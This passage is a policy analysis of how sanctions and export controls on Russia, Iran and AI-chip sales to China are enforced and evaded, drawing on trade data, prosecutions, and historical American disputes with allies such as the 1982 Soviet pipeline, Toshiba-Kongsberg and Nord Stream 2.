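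The mark-up on Chinese goods doubled in 2023, as China took over from Western suppliers, and continued to grow afterwards. Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate rise in the mark-up after Biden's order. If the order had frightened away many Chinese manufacturers, those who remained should have been able to charge more. The added cost may have gone to agents who arranged the payments, and customs prices would not include their fees. Either way, the threat seems to have made payments harder without making the goods much scarcer.

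These numbers are uncertain. In 2021, Russia was already paying China more than other buyers did, perhaps because it ordered better versions of the same goods, and a single customs code can cover both cheap and expensive products. Risinger and Hilgenstock capped extreme prices and warn that different methods can change the conclusions. If mark-ups rose, the volume of goods fell further than their value. For example, if an index of import value drops from 100 to 45 while prices rise by 30 percent, the volume index drops to about 35.

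How far Russia's imports recovered depended heavily on the type of good. Computer-controlled machine tools are the only group of battlefield goods that Russia now imports in greater quantity than before the controls. Western companies had supplied most of them, but Chinese makers could build acceptable substitutes, and Russia paid roughly four times the usual price. Imports of advanced electronics have not recovered. Russia's wartime purchases of the most sensitive chips through Hong Kong, many of them probably resold Western chips, have not replaced even the roughly $20 million a month it bought from the Netherlands in 2021. DUV immersion machines are more like the chips, since no Chinese toolmaker yet sells an equivalent.

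### Why big Chinese banks escaped

In January 2025 the Treasury used its power to blacklist Keremet Bank, a small Kyrgyz lender that it accused of helping a Russian state bank evade sanctions. It has not cut off any large Chinese bank over Russia.

One reason is that the large banks gave the United States less cause to penalize them. Their dollar business was worth far more than their Russian clients, and they had started refusing payments before anyone penalized them. Ma (2026), in *Do China-Russia trade payment frictions show limits of de-dollarisation?*, reports that the threat was still slowing payments in June 2026, as Chinese banks tightened their checks and routed money through intermediaries.

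The other reason to doubt a full cut-off is the damage it would do. China's biggest state banks are the largest in the world and handle payments for American importers and exporters. Cutting one off could disrupt markets far from Russia, and Beijing would almost certainly retaliate. A Chinese bank might therefore think a full cut-off very unlikely and still comply, because a tiny probability (p) multiplied by an enormous loss (L) can exceed the profit on Russian business.

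That reasoning fails for small banks. BlackSeaNews' *WSJ*, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report from November 2026, describes an obscure Chinese bank that has become a hub for billions in payments involving Russia and Iran, much as Bank of Kunlun once was for Iranian oil. Companies can also stop using yuan. According to Bankingnews' *Αμερικανικό μπλόκο στο γιουάν* (2026), a Greek news report, the yuan's share of payments for Russian exports has dropped to 22 percent because Chinese banks fear sanctions, and the rouble now dominates Russia's trade with Asia. If that is right, the threat is still changing how Russia gets paid nearly three years later, but it has not stopped the trade.

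### Penalties on buyers of Russian oil

Washington was less willing to enforce threats that concerned oil. Trump placed a duty on Indian goods in August 2025 but no equivalent duty on Chinese goods, although China buys more Russian oil. His order also exempted some categories of goods, including those already subject to separate national-security tariffs (White House, 2025). He lifted the duty with *Modifying Duties to Address Threats to the United States* (2026), and eight months later, in October 2026, India was still among the largest buyers of Russian crude.

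On 22 October 2025 the US Treasury blacklisted Russia's two biggest oil companies, Rosneft and Lukoil, along with 34 subsidiaries. Foreign refiners that kept buying from them risked secondary sanctions. China's state oil companies, which had the most to lose, stopped seeking Russian cargoes for four months. Independent Chinese refiners bought the discounted oil instead, and China's seaborne imports of Russian oil reached a record 1.92 million barrels a day in February 2026, according to the *Monthly oil & gas newsletter* (2026) of AmCham, the American business chamber in Russia.

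Then the war with Iran drove up oil prices. The average price of Russian export oil rose from $43.7 a barrel in January 2026 to $95.1 in April, according to *Russia Chartbook* (Hilgenstock, Pavytska and Talalaievskyi, 2026). In March the Treasury issued a temporary waiver for Russian oil, and the Chinese state companies resumed buying it within weeks. China's imports of Russian oil in the first half of 2026 were 17 percent higher than a year earlier, according to *Weekly Review 32/2026* (2026) from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute.

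The last of these waivers ran out on 16 June and the Treasury did not renew it, according to Lrytas' *JAV visiškai atnaujino sankcijas Rusijos „Rosneft“ ir „Lukoil* (2026), a Lithuanian news report. Other exemptions continue, including one for Lukoil's filling stations outside Russia, which the Treasury extended in October until April 2027. It covers about 2,000 stations, including about 200 in New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, according to h.ua's *Мінфін США продовжив санкційні винятки для «Лукойлу» до 24 квітня 2027 року* (2026).

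Congress tried to make the tariff threat harder to drop. Its September 2026 act gave Trump 30 days to impose tariffs on the largest buyers of Russian energy, and also covered the top five countries that help Russia evade oil sanctions. It exempted some countries that were cutting back on Russian gas (IANS, *Trump signs law expanding sanctions against Russia*, 2026). The tariff powers last five years (Congressional Research Service, *Tariff Authorities in the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry responded that it reserved the right to take "all necessary measures" (Meduza, *China says it reserves the right to take ‘all necessary measures’*, 2026).

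On 16 October, two days before the deadline, Trump signed an order that both imposed and waived the 100 percent duties. He also waived most of the act's sanctions on foreign persons, with no end date, according to IANS's *Trump waives Russia oil tariffs under Graham Act, bringing relief to India* (2026). Two members of Congress, one from each party, had asked that any waiver be narrow and temporary. Trump was trying to lower energy prices, according to CBS News' *Trump waives tariffs on largest buyers of Russian oil* (2026). That February, he had similarly authorised tariffs on Iran's trading partners without imposing any, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Sets Process for Iran Tariffs But Does Not Apply Them* (2026).

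| Threat | What third parties did | What Washington did next |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of dollar accounts, December 2023 | Large banks refused payments; smaller ones took over | Widened it in June 2024; still in force |
| Tariff on India, August 2025 | India remained a large buyer | Lifted it in February 2026 |
| Sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil, October 2025 | Chinese state companies paused; independent refiners bought more | Waived oil sales from March to June 2026; filling stations still exempt |
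| Tariffs on the top five buyers, September 2026 | China threatened countermeasures | Waived them in October 2026 |

The bank threat survived partly because enforcing it against a Kyrgyz lender cost Americans nothing. Enforcing the oil threats would have raised petrol prices, and Washington eased those threats as prices rose. Penalties on ASML would be more like the oil threats, because they would hurt American chipmakers while demand for AI chips is high. ASML's managers have also seen a president waive a penalty that Congress had ordered, so they would reasonably think enforcement less likely.

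### The EU's own measures against third countries

European governments had long condemned American penalties on companies outside the United States, including those over Nord Stream 2, a Russian gas pipeline to Germany. The war in Ukraine brought them closer to the American approach. In June 2023 the EU gave itself the power to ban exports of certain goods to countries that let those goods through to Russia. It has also put Chinese, Turkish and Emirati companies on its own restricted list. In July 2025 it barred European companies from dealing with two small Chinese banks near the Russian border, and in October it listed Chinese refineries.

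These rules bind only people and companies under EU jurisdiction, but the foreign bank still loses its European business, as it would lose its American business under secondary sanctions. China retaliated in August 2025 by barring two Lithuanian banks from dealing with Chinese organisations. Because the EU has used such measures itself, it would find it harder to object in principle to an American penalty on a Dutch toolmaker, though it could still object to the choice of target.

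The EU has stayed cautious with larger Chinese companies. Deryugina and Shepotylo (2026), in *China's Support for Russia*, calculate that China supplies close to 60 percent of Russia's imports, and argue that Europe has barely used its leverage as a buyer of about $560 billion of Chinese goods a year. They want the EU to offer China staged market access in return for a verified end to military supplies, and to threaten serious consequences if the supplies continue. They expect China to retaliate, and propose compensating the member states that suffer most.

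European governments have struggled to agree even on measures that would cost their own companies money. In July 2026 the EU let its companies keep transferring Russian liquefied gas to ships bound for third countries, which it had planned to ban from January 2027. Greece, which has one of the world's largest fleets of gas tankers, had asked for the exemption, according to the Ukrainian government's *Sanctions monitoring report* (2026). The exemption will last a year and then renew automatically.

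## Court records and investigations: how evasion networks respond

The trade data on Russia showed small local companies taking over business that Western multinationals had given up. Indictments, settlements and official investigations show how some of these companies worked and what happened to the people behind them. These records cover only evaders who got caught, and prosecutors decide which of those to charge, so the records are better evidence of how evasion works than of how much there is.

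The table compares intermediaries serving Iran, Russia and China's AI industry. Most of the figures for Iran and Russia come from *China's Facilitation of Sanctions and Export Control Evasion* (Ayres and Tsering, 2025), a staff paper for a US congressional commission. Most of the chip figures come from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Epoch AI counts in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing capacity.

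| | Iran | Russia | AI chips to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Crude exports of $46.7bn in 2024, over 90 percent to China | Over $300m a month of high-priority goods from China in 2024 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025 |
| Price | Oil sold $10–30 a barrel below the benchmark | About four times what China's other customers pay | Often 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price |
| Intermediaries | Front companies, tanker owners, small banks | Resellers, many in Hong Kong | Server dealers, data-centre companies, brokers |
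| First shipment to charges | ZTE: about seven years | A Brooklyn network: about a year | Two California cases: roughly three years |
| Penalties | Blacklisting; $892m from ZTE | Blacklisting; prison sentences | Arrests and indictments; new licence rules |

### Who replaces the established sellers

Ayres and Tsering describe a typical Iranian oil sale, in which a Chinese buyer signs a contract with an Iranian front company in Hong Kong. A second front company poses as the shipper, and false papers list another country, such as Malaysia, as the oil's origin. The cargo travels on the "shadow fleet", ageing tankers with obscure owners and often no ordinary insurance. Iran's fleet grew from about 70 ships in 2020 to nearly 550 in 2025. Many of those ships began carrying Russian oil after 2022, which may be why S&P Global counted only 155 tankers under Iranian control in November 2024. Ships and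 front companies set up for one sanctioned country can serve another, so Russia did not have to build an entirely new network.

Russia's suppliers in Hong Kong can form a company quickly, hide its owners and dissolve it when Washington blacklists it. In June 2024 the Commerce Department put Hong Kong addresses on the Entity List because so many shell companies had registered at them. The listing makes those addresses harder to reuse, but new companies can rent other ones.

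Some suppliers worked inside the United States. In October 2023 American prosecutors charged three people over two small Brooklyn companies that had sent 298 shipments of electronics, worth about $10 million, to Russia in about a year. Ukrainian forces had found components of the same makes and models in captured Russian weapons. A court later sentenced one of the three to 40 months in prison.

Most allegations about China's role in supplying Iran concern dual-use technology, missile materials and help with evading sanctions, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Iran Fact Sheet* (2026). The best-known case is unusual because the seller was a large company, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker ZTE. It pleaded guilty in 2017 to shipping about $32 million of American goods to Iran over almost six years. The Commerce Department later found that ZTE had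 lied about disciplining the staff involved, and cut off its American supplies in April 2018. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. Trump restored the supplies in July, after the company agreed to pay another $1 billion. Washington had this leverage because ZTE needed American parts to make its products, a weakness that a shell company in Hong Kong doesn't share.

AI chips attract bigger intermediaries than the Russian electronics trade does, probably because a few pallets can be worth millions of dollars. On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a California server business. He is accused of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that prosecutors say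 the servers were shipped through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024 under false end-user papers. The business received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months of 2024. The owner allegedly bought 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy just under 1,100 servers. No court has yet tried the charges, which carry up to 20 years in prison for each of two conspiracy counts.

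In March 2026, prosecutors brought a larger case, charging a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro, an employee and a contractor in connection with $2.5 billion of servers. According to Epoch AI, the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of them in China, all shipped in April and May 2025, but other passages suggest prosecutors believe at least half of the $2.5 billion went there. A Bangkok company reportedly received the servers. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, points out that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and that all of Thailand has only a few hundred. He also notes that in most of the alleged cases, a little-known company ordered far more chips than its business could plausibly use and got them anyway.

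According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does unless they know that it intends to divert the chips. However, they must ask questions when there are warning signs, and they may not avoid learning the answers.

Other governments also prosecute smugglers. In Singapore, the head of Aperia, a cloud company that was one of Nvidia's official partners, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation. Taiwan has charged nine people over exports of Nvidia's B300 chips, according to *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* (Tom's Hardware). These prosecutions can reach people whom an American court could try only after extradition, so they are useful cooperation even where a government's own controls differ from Washington's.

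The Commerce Department has also said that shipments of advanced chips to five countries would need licences, with an exception for American-headquartered businesses, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Nvidia reportedly told its partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Some customers there are surely legitimate, so the halt looks like the over-compliance that banks showed towards Iran and Russia.

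### What delay and price reveal

Tanker trackers detect Iranian oil shipments quickly, but detection alone does not stop the sale. Investigators usually learn of chip shipments long afterwards. In August 2025 prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people over exports that had allegedly begun in October 2022, according to Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*. They observe that investigators in the California cases worked backwards from shipping and payment records, months or years later. If a chip is useful for about five years, a buyer who has it for three before anyone is charged has already had more than half of its value, and can keep using it after an arrest in California.

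A smuggler's mark-up should reflect the risk. Iran's discount of $10 to $30 a barrel costs it about $6 billion to $17.5 billion a year, at the 1.6 million barrels a day that one tracking group estimated for July 2025. Sanctions can therefore take a large share of the proceeds even when they fail to stop the oil.

The premium on banned AI chips varies a lot. In one case that Epoch AI lists, servers worth about $50 million at the maker's price sold for $103 million. In another, servers worth $180 million sold for $230 million, only 28 percent more. A Chinese AI company that can get banned chips for 28 percent extra does not face a severe shortage. One reason the premium can be this low is that selling controlled chips is legal inside China, so dealers there run little risk, and most of the risk falls on the people who move the chips across borders.

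### How many chips get through

Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI computing capacity. This figure is the average of two estimates. The first starts from alleged cases of diversion, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then scales the result up to account for undetected cases.

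Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips have been diverted to China depends most on the share it assumes investigators and journalists have detected. It puts that share at about a quarter, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 200,000 chips were known to have reached China, the total would be 800,000 at that rate, 250,000 at 80 percent, and 2 million at 10 percent. Epoch AI considers all three rates plausible.

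Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, also account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total. Megaspeed is a Singaporean company that rents computing power to Chinese customers and imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of them, which Epoch AI counts as roughly 111,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia has since said that it found "substantially" all of the chips in other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia is right, the alleged total falls to about 171,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI published its estimate before Nvidia's statement, but it already allowed for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

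The second method estimates the number of dealers in China and multiplies it by what each one sells. It produces a median of 700,000, against 530,000 for the first method. This agreement offers only limited reassurance, because both methods draw on some of the same press investigations. Sales per dealer are also very uncertain, ranging from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. CNAS (2025), whose method Epoch AI adapted, found 132 Chinese listings for controlled chips on three online marketplaces. The advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS considered those figures patchy and probably unreliable. It estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand.

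More recent estimates are higher. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that smuggled chips provide 22 percent of Chinese AI companies' computing power and chips rented abroad another 24 percent, according to 정 (2026), in *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*, a Korean news report. The think tank expects Chinese AI companies to have the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s by the end of 2026, so 22 percent would be about a million. On 4 December, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an article in the chip industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, that is about 1.1 million H100s. Part of the increase over Epoch AI's figure may be another year of smuggling.

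Senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the smuggling estimates on 3 December, and McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, thinks important questions remain unanswered. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since Washington allowed their sale in December 2025. All the central estimates of smuggled chips are far higher.

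Trade data provides some evidence that does not depend on prosecutors. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Smuggling could explain the gap, but there are innocent explanations for part of it. Customs offices often record imports by country of origin and exports by first destination, so a Malaysian-built server sent through Hong Kong could appear in China's imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's exports to China.

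Chinese purchase records show where some of the chips go. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the Washington non-profit C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used such records to trace chips to universities. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists a Chinese state institute that awarded a contract for four A100s, which have been restricted since October 2022, to a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. An investigator would be unlikely to notice a parcel of four chips in transit.

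Tencent's own publications also show that it used restricted chips. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) found that the company's researchers had reported using A100s, and that settings in its published code matched Nvidia's data-centre chips. This does not prove smuggling, because Tencent could have bought A100s before the controls or rented them abroad. Renting was generally legal until November 2026, when the United States began requiring licences for large rentals to Chinese companies.

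### Why a lithography machine is harder to divert

AI chips are easier to smuggle than DUV immersion machines. An eight-chip AI server weighs about 130 kilograms and travels as ordinary freight, while an immersion machine weighs tens of tonnes and has to be taken apart to be moved. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, an amount that can be hidden among thousands of buyers and resellers. ASML sold about 130 immersion machines in 2024. Three percent of those would be about four machines, each worth tens of millions of euros, and ASML would know who had ordered each one.

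The buyer of a smuggled server can plug it in and run widely available software. A lithography machine needs the maker's engineers to install and calibrate it in a clean room and to service it regularly. Those engineers would notice if a machine had moved, and the maker could refuse to service it. A toolmaker that complies therefore also helps to detect diversion, whereas Nvidia may have no further contact with a chip after a distributor has sold it.

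Controlled tools have still reached forbidden fabs, but the known routes are different. One is the alleged transfer to SMIC of tools that other Chinese companies could buy legally. Tom's Hardware's *US Govt Says Banned Chipmaking Equipment Still Ends Up in China* reports that the US-China commission blamed loopholes in the October 2023 rules. These gaps mostly concern which buyers and machines the rules cover, so closing them depends more on legislators and allied governments than on customs officers.

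The Iranian and Russian networks are therefore a better guide to what will happen with AI chips than with new lithography machines. Spare parts for the machines are the exception, because many are small enough to be shipped like chips. Penalties on large chip distributors would probably push sales towards smaller traders, as they did for bearings and oil.

### What location checks could add

A trusted server can estimate a chip's location by sending it a message and timing its signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 2 milliseconds must be no more than about 200 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald think this could work on existing chips at fairly low cost, and within about a year.

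Such checks would help officials detect smuggling sooner. If a chip sold to a Malaysian data centre responded too slowly, or stopped responding, officials could investigate within days and block the buyer's next order. Regular checks would also show what proportion of exported chips goes missing, so estimates of smuggling would depend less on guesses about how much of it investigators detect. Sellers would find it harder to claim ignorance, and a higher chance of being caught would raise p in the compliance inequality for distributors and data-centre companies that have other business to lose.

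Physical inspections can be fooled. Prosecutors say the defendants in the Supermicro case showed inspectors non-working replicas in place of servers that had already gone to China. Inspectors are also scarce. The Commerce Department had 8 export-control officers abroad in 2025 and plans to have 20 by the end of 2026, and 65 by the end of 2027 if Congress approves the money.

The timing method reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when smugglers usually divert them. A smuggler could also relay the messages to a chip in China through a site in an approved country, if the permitted delay is long enough to hide the extra distance. Rajaraman and colleagues found that reply times over ordinary 5G varied by 39 milliseconds even without a relay, enough to hide a relay of about 3,900 kilometres by their formula. Their design, which builds a 5G radio into the chip package,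 reduces the variation to 2.6 milliseconds and the distance a relay could hide to about 260 kilometres. They have tested it only in simulation, and it would require new hardware.

Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest running timing checks and sending inspectors when a chip fails one. But the checks would work only if the sale required the buyer to keep the chip connected. They would not help find chips already smuggled into China, because the owners have no reason to respond to them.

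## Case histories: earlier American penalties against allies' companies

Chip toolmakers sell complicated machines under long contracts, so the closest precedents for the chip dispute are American threats against industrial companies in allied countries. Washington made such threats over a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982, machine tools in 1987, Cuba, Iran and Libya in 1996, and another Russian gas pipeline in 2019. The main allied governments opposed the American position in every case except the one about machine tools, and wherever they opposed it, Washington eventually suspended, waived or withdrew much of the penalty.

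### The Soviet gas pipeline, 1982

In 1981 West European companies won contracts to equip a 4,650-kilometre pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to West Germany, France and other countries. The pipeline needed 120 large turbines to drive the 41 compressor stations that would move the gas. According to the CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* (1982), AEG-Kanis in West Germany, Nuovo Pignone in Italy and John Brown in Britain were to build the turbines to a General Electric design, with rotors supplied by General Electric.

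Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981. President Reagan blamed Moscow and banned American sales of equipment for transporting and refining oil and gas, which stopped General Electric from exporting the rotors. But a French company, Alsthom-Atlantique, made the same rotors under licence, and the Soviets had already ordered 40 from it. On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies using American licences. Violators risked fines and a "denial order", which cuts a company off from American goods and technology.

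The legal argument resembled the one behind today's foreign direct product rule. American companies that licensed technology abroad had to include a clause in which the buyer promised to obey US export regulations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Soviet Pipeline* (1982). The European Community (1982), the forerunner of the EU, argued in a formal protest that goods and technology have no nationality, and that private contracts could not give Washington authority over companies in Europe. It also pointed out that Reagan had used his foreign-policy powers rather than his national-security ones, so he could not claim to be protecting the United States from a threat. That objection would be weaker against the chip rules, which Washington justifies on national-security grounds.

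Dresser Industries, an oil-equipment company in Dallas, obeyed the American export controls and told its French subsidiary, Dresser France, to stop work on 21 compressors. The French government then used a 1959 law to requisition the subsidiary's services and ordered it to deliver, according to Hardt and Gold's *Soviet Gas Pipeline* (1982). According to a newspaper report in the Papers Past archive, Dresser France held back the first shipment for three days while diplomats tried to avoid a confrontation, and then the ship sailed. John Brown, Nuovo Pignone and AEG-Kanis also delivered turbines.

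These companies had a lot to lose by complying. AEG-Kanis's parent, which filed for receivership in August 1982, was counting on a pipeline contract worth $265 million. Lee compares the value of each country's pipeline contracts with its producers' exports of similar goods to the United States. West Germany had $840 million in contracts and $556 million in exports, France had $615 million and $184 million, and Britain had $135 million and $121 million. In the compliance inequality, R was larger than L for all three countries, so if those exports were all that was at risk, even a penalty that was certain to be imposed would not have made compliance worthwhile. The comparison leaves out the American parts these companies needed, and a ban lasting several years would have cost them more than the export figures Lee uses.

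Their governments also made defiance easier. France ordered its companies to honour their contracts on 22 July. Britain gave four companies the same order on 2 August, under a law passed in 1980 to protect British trade from foreign interference, and later gave it to two more. Italy said its contracts would stand, and West Germany supported its companies without issuing an order. Even Margaret Thatcher, whose country would not receive the gas, publicly rejected the American position.

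When the first ship left France in late August, the Commerce Department carried out its threat and barred Dresser France and its French partner Creusot-Loire from receiving any American goods, services or technology. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige hoped this would deter other companies, but Italian, British and West German companies shipped equipment in the following weeks.

About a week after the first orders, the administration limited the bans to oil and gas equipment. Some officials had already argued for treating John Brown more leniently. One said a full denial order "could destroy the firm, and the British are good allies", according to another report in Papers Past. Washington declined to impose the full order because it was so severe. A Dresser executive said the restrictions on his company would not affect the pipeline order at all.

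Reagan lifted the controls on 13 November. Four days earlier, according to National Security Council minutes (1982), Secretary of State George Shultz had argued that leaving them in place until the Soviets finished the pipeline would look like failure. Baldrige thought the controls were at their most effective and would weaken within a couple of years as companies found ways around them. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted to suspend enforcement but keep the threat until the allies made firm commitments. He noted that Alsthom had shown no sign of replacing General Electric in the four months since June, and that most observers thought it would need at least two years.

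In return, Reagan said in an address (Reagan Library, 1982), the allies agreed to sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives, to strengthen existing controls on strategic goods and to monitor lending to Moscow. France announced the same day that it was not a party to the agreement, according to Ultimate70s' news digest *Saturday November 13, 1982* (1982). Lee finds that European companies signed more than $1.5 billion of major energy contracts with the Soviet Union during the five months of the main study.

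The penalties probably delayed the pipeline but could not have stopped it. The administration predicted a delay of up to two years. In August 1982 the CIA expected the first gas to arrive on time through existing pipes, and the new line to reach nearly full volume in 1987, about a year late. Twenty General Electric rotors were already in Europe, and with the 40 from Alsthom they would equip half of the turbines. A pipeline can carry most of its planned volume without all of its compressors. By the end of 1983 the Soviets had welded the pipe together but built only one or two of the 41 compressor stations, according to Time's *East-West*. Construction problems may account for part of that delay.

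American companies lost business that never fully came back. In 1978 Caterpillar held 85 percent of the Soviet market, but six years later it held only about 15 percent, and Japan's Komatsu had picked up most of the difference, according to Multinational Monitor (1987). The fall began before Reagan took office, so his ban explains only some of it. General Electric recovered its West European customers, but its Italian and West German licensees began looking for other suppliers or developing their own equipment. Clayton and colleagues' model predicts this response, which came after a dispute of less than a year.

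### Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg, 1987

The allies that rejected the pipeline controls had been restricting exports to the Soviet bloc for decades through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Founded in 1949 and based in Paris, CoCom eventually had 17 members: the United States, Japan, Australia and most of NATO. They agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear goods and militarily useful technology to withhold, and each enforced the lists under its own law. CoCom had no treaty behind it and could not punish anyone, so the controls depended on how seriously each government enforced them.

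In 1980 the Soviet Union tried to buy machines that could cut propellers quiet enough to help submarines avoid detection. No CoCom member could legally supply them. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company half owned by the electronics group Toshiba, wanted the $17 million contract, according to The Christian Science Monitor. It sold the Soviets four milling machines and arranged for Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, to supply the computer controls. The machines could move a cutting tool along nine axes at once, but Toshiba Machine obtained Japanese clearance by describing them as simpler two-axis machines, according to TIMEWELL's *Export control violation case studies* (2026).

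It is not clear how the sale came to light, but the machines were already in use by then. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case* gives two accounts. In one, an employee of a trading company involved in the deal tried to blackmail his colleagues and then reported them to CoCom. In the other, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and worked out why.

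The companies had ignored the threat of mild penalties under Japanese and Norwegian law. American retaliation came afterwards and threatened far more of Toshiba's business. In the summer of 1987 the US Senate voted to ban all of the group's products for two to five years, and Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. An American law firm hired by Toshiba found that top managers at Toshiba Machine had authorised the deception.

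Japan and Norway accepted that the sale was wrong and that their penalties were too weak, according to American talking points released by the CIA (1987). They did not order their companies to defy Washington, as the Europeans had in 1982. Japan had previously relied on exporters to fill in their applications truthfully, a system that had worked without major controversy for more than three decades, according to the National Academies. It now raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five and the maximum export ban from one year to three. Norway's government drafted a new export control law. Too much time had passed for Japanese prosecutors to bring charges over the machines, so they charged the company over software it had exported without a licence. A court gave judgment in March 1988.

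Reagan did not want Congress to require sanctions. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1987), he argued that the real problem was weak national export controls, which allied governments were responsible for fixing. American manufacturers that used Toshiba parts also lobbied against a full import ban. In 1988 Congress settled for narrower import restrictions and, according to the executive order reproduced by CustomsMobile, a three-year ban on federal purchases from Toshiba, Kongsberg and the two subsidiaries involved.

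For future cases, Congress also required the president to sanction a foreign company for two to five years if it broke its own country's CoCom controls and substantially improved certain Soviet military capabilities, according to GovInfo's *Multilateral export control violations*. The penalty enforced rules that Japan and Norway had already adopted, so neither government could plausibly object that the rules were foreign.

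The US bans expired after three years, but the stricter Japanese penalties remained. CoCom closed in 1994, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, lets each member decide what to sell. The allies therefore have no equivalent agreement on chipmaking tools for China, and Washington could not rely on the Toshiba precedent to penalize a sale that Dutch law allows.

### The Cuba and Iran–Libya laws, 1996

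The end of the Cold War removed the enemy that had held CoCom together. In 1996 Congress tried to punish foreign companies for business that their own governments considered legitimate. In March, after Cuba shot down two unarmed American planes, it passed the Helms–Burton Act. The act lets Americans sue foreign companies that profit from property Cuba confiscated from them, and bars those companies' executives and their families from entering the United States. In August Congress passed the Iran–Libya Sanctions Act, which required the president to penalise foreign companies that invested more than $40 million a year in either country's oil and gas industry.

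Some companies gave way. STET, an Italian telecoms company, agreed to compensate the American group ITT for using its former telephone network in Cuba. In 2007 the Austrian bank Bawag, which American investors were buying, closed its Cuban customers' accounts. Total, however, signed a contract worth about $2 billion in September 1997, with Russian and Malaysian partners, to develop part of Iran's South Pars gas field. It had just sold its refining business in the United States, so it had less to lose than when it left the same field in 2018.

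The EU filed a complaint with the World Trade Organization (WTO) in October 1996 and adopted its blocking law the next month. It also investigated STET for settling with ITT, and Austria threatened legal action against Bawag for dropping its Cuban customers.

President Clinton largely avoided imposing the penalties. He suspended the right to sue under Helms–Burton every six months, although his administration barred executives of a few foreign companies from entering the United States. In May 1998 he waived the penalties on Total and its partners in return for European promises to help stop Iran from acquiring weapons technology. The United States penalized no company under the Iran–Libya act until 2010.

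The EU agreed to press Cuba on democracy and human rights, dropped its WTO complaint and kept the blocking law. Clinton's successors continued the suspensions until 2019, when Trump allowed the lawsuits to proceed.

Preble and Early say the EU's blocking law successfully protected companies from the Cuba sanctions in the 1990s. Lee gives more weight to Clinton's reluctance to enforce them. Congress had driven the sanctions law, and Clinton signalled at once that he wanted a compromise. European governments concluded that they risked little by defying it, even though potential claims against their companies came to almost $2 billion. Lee's explanation is more convincing, because the blocking law failed to keep large companies in Iran in 2018, when the president did intend to enforce the sanctions.

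Neither law achieved its main aim in Europe, since the EU did not join the Cuban embargo and Total developed its gas field in Iran. The Iran–Libya act may still have discouraged other investors, as Drezner suggests.

### Nord Stream 2, 2019–2021

Like the pipeline Reagan opposed, Nord Stream 2 was meant to bring more Russian gas to Germany, this time under the Baltic Sea. Shagina, in *A tale of two pipelines*, sees strong similarities between the two disputes, including the anger that American penalties caused in western Europe. The companies, however, responded differently.

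On 20 December 2019 Trump signed a law threatening to freeze the assets of companies that provided ships to build the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline, and to bar their executives from the United States. Two days earlier, Senators Ted Cruz and Ron Johnson had written to the head of Allseas, the Swiss-based company doing most of the work, warning of potentially fatal penalties if it laid pipe for even one more day. Allseas stopped within a day of the signing. It had about 160 of the pipeline's 2,460 kilometres left to lay, roughly 6 percent, and its other work around the world depended on banks, insurers and oil companies that needed the American market.

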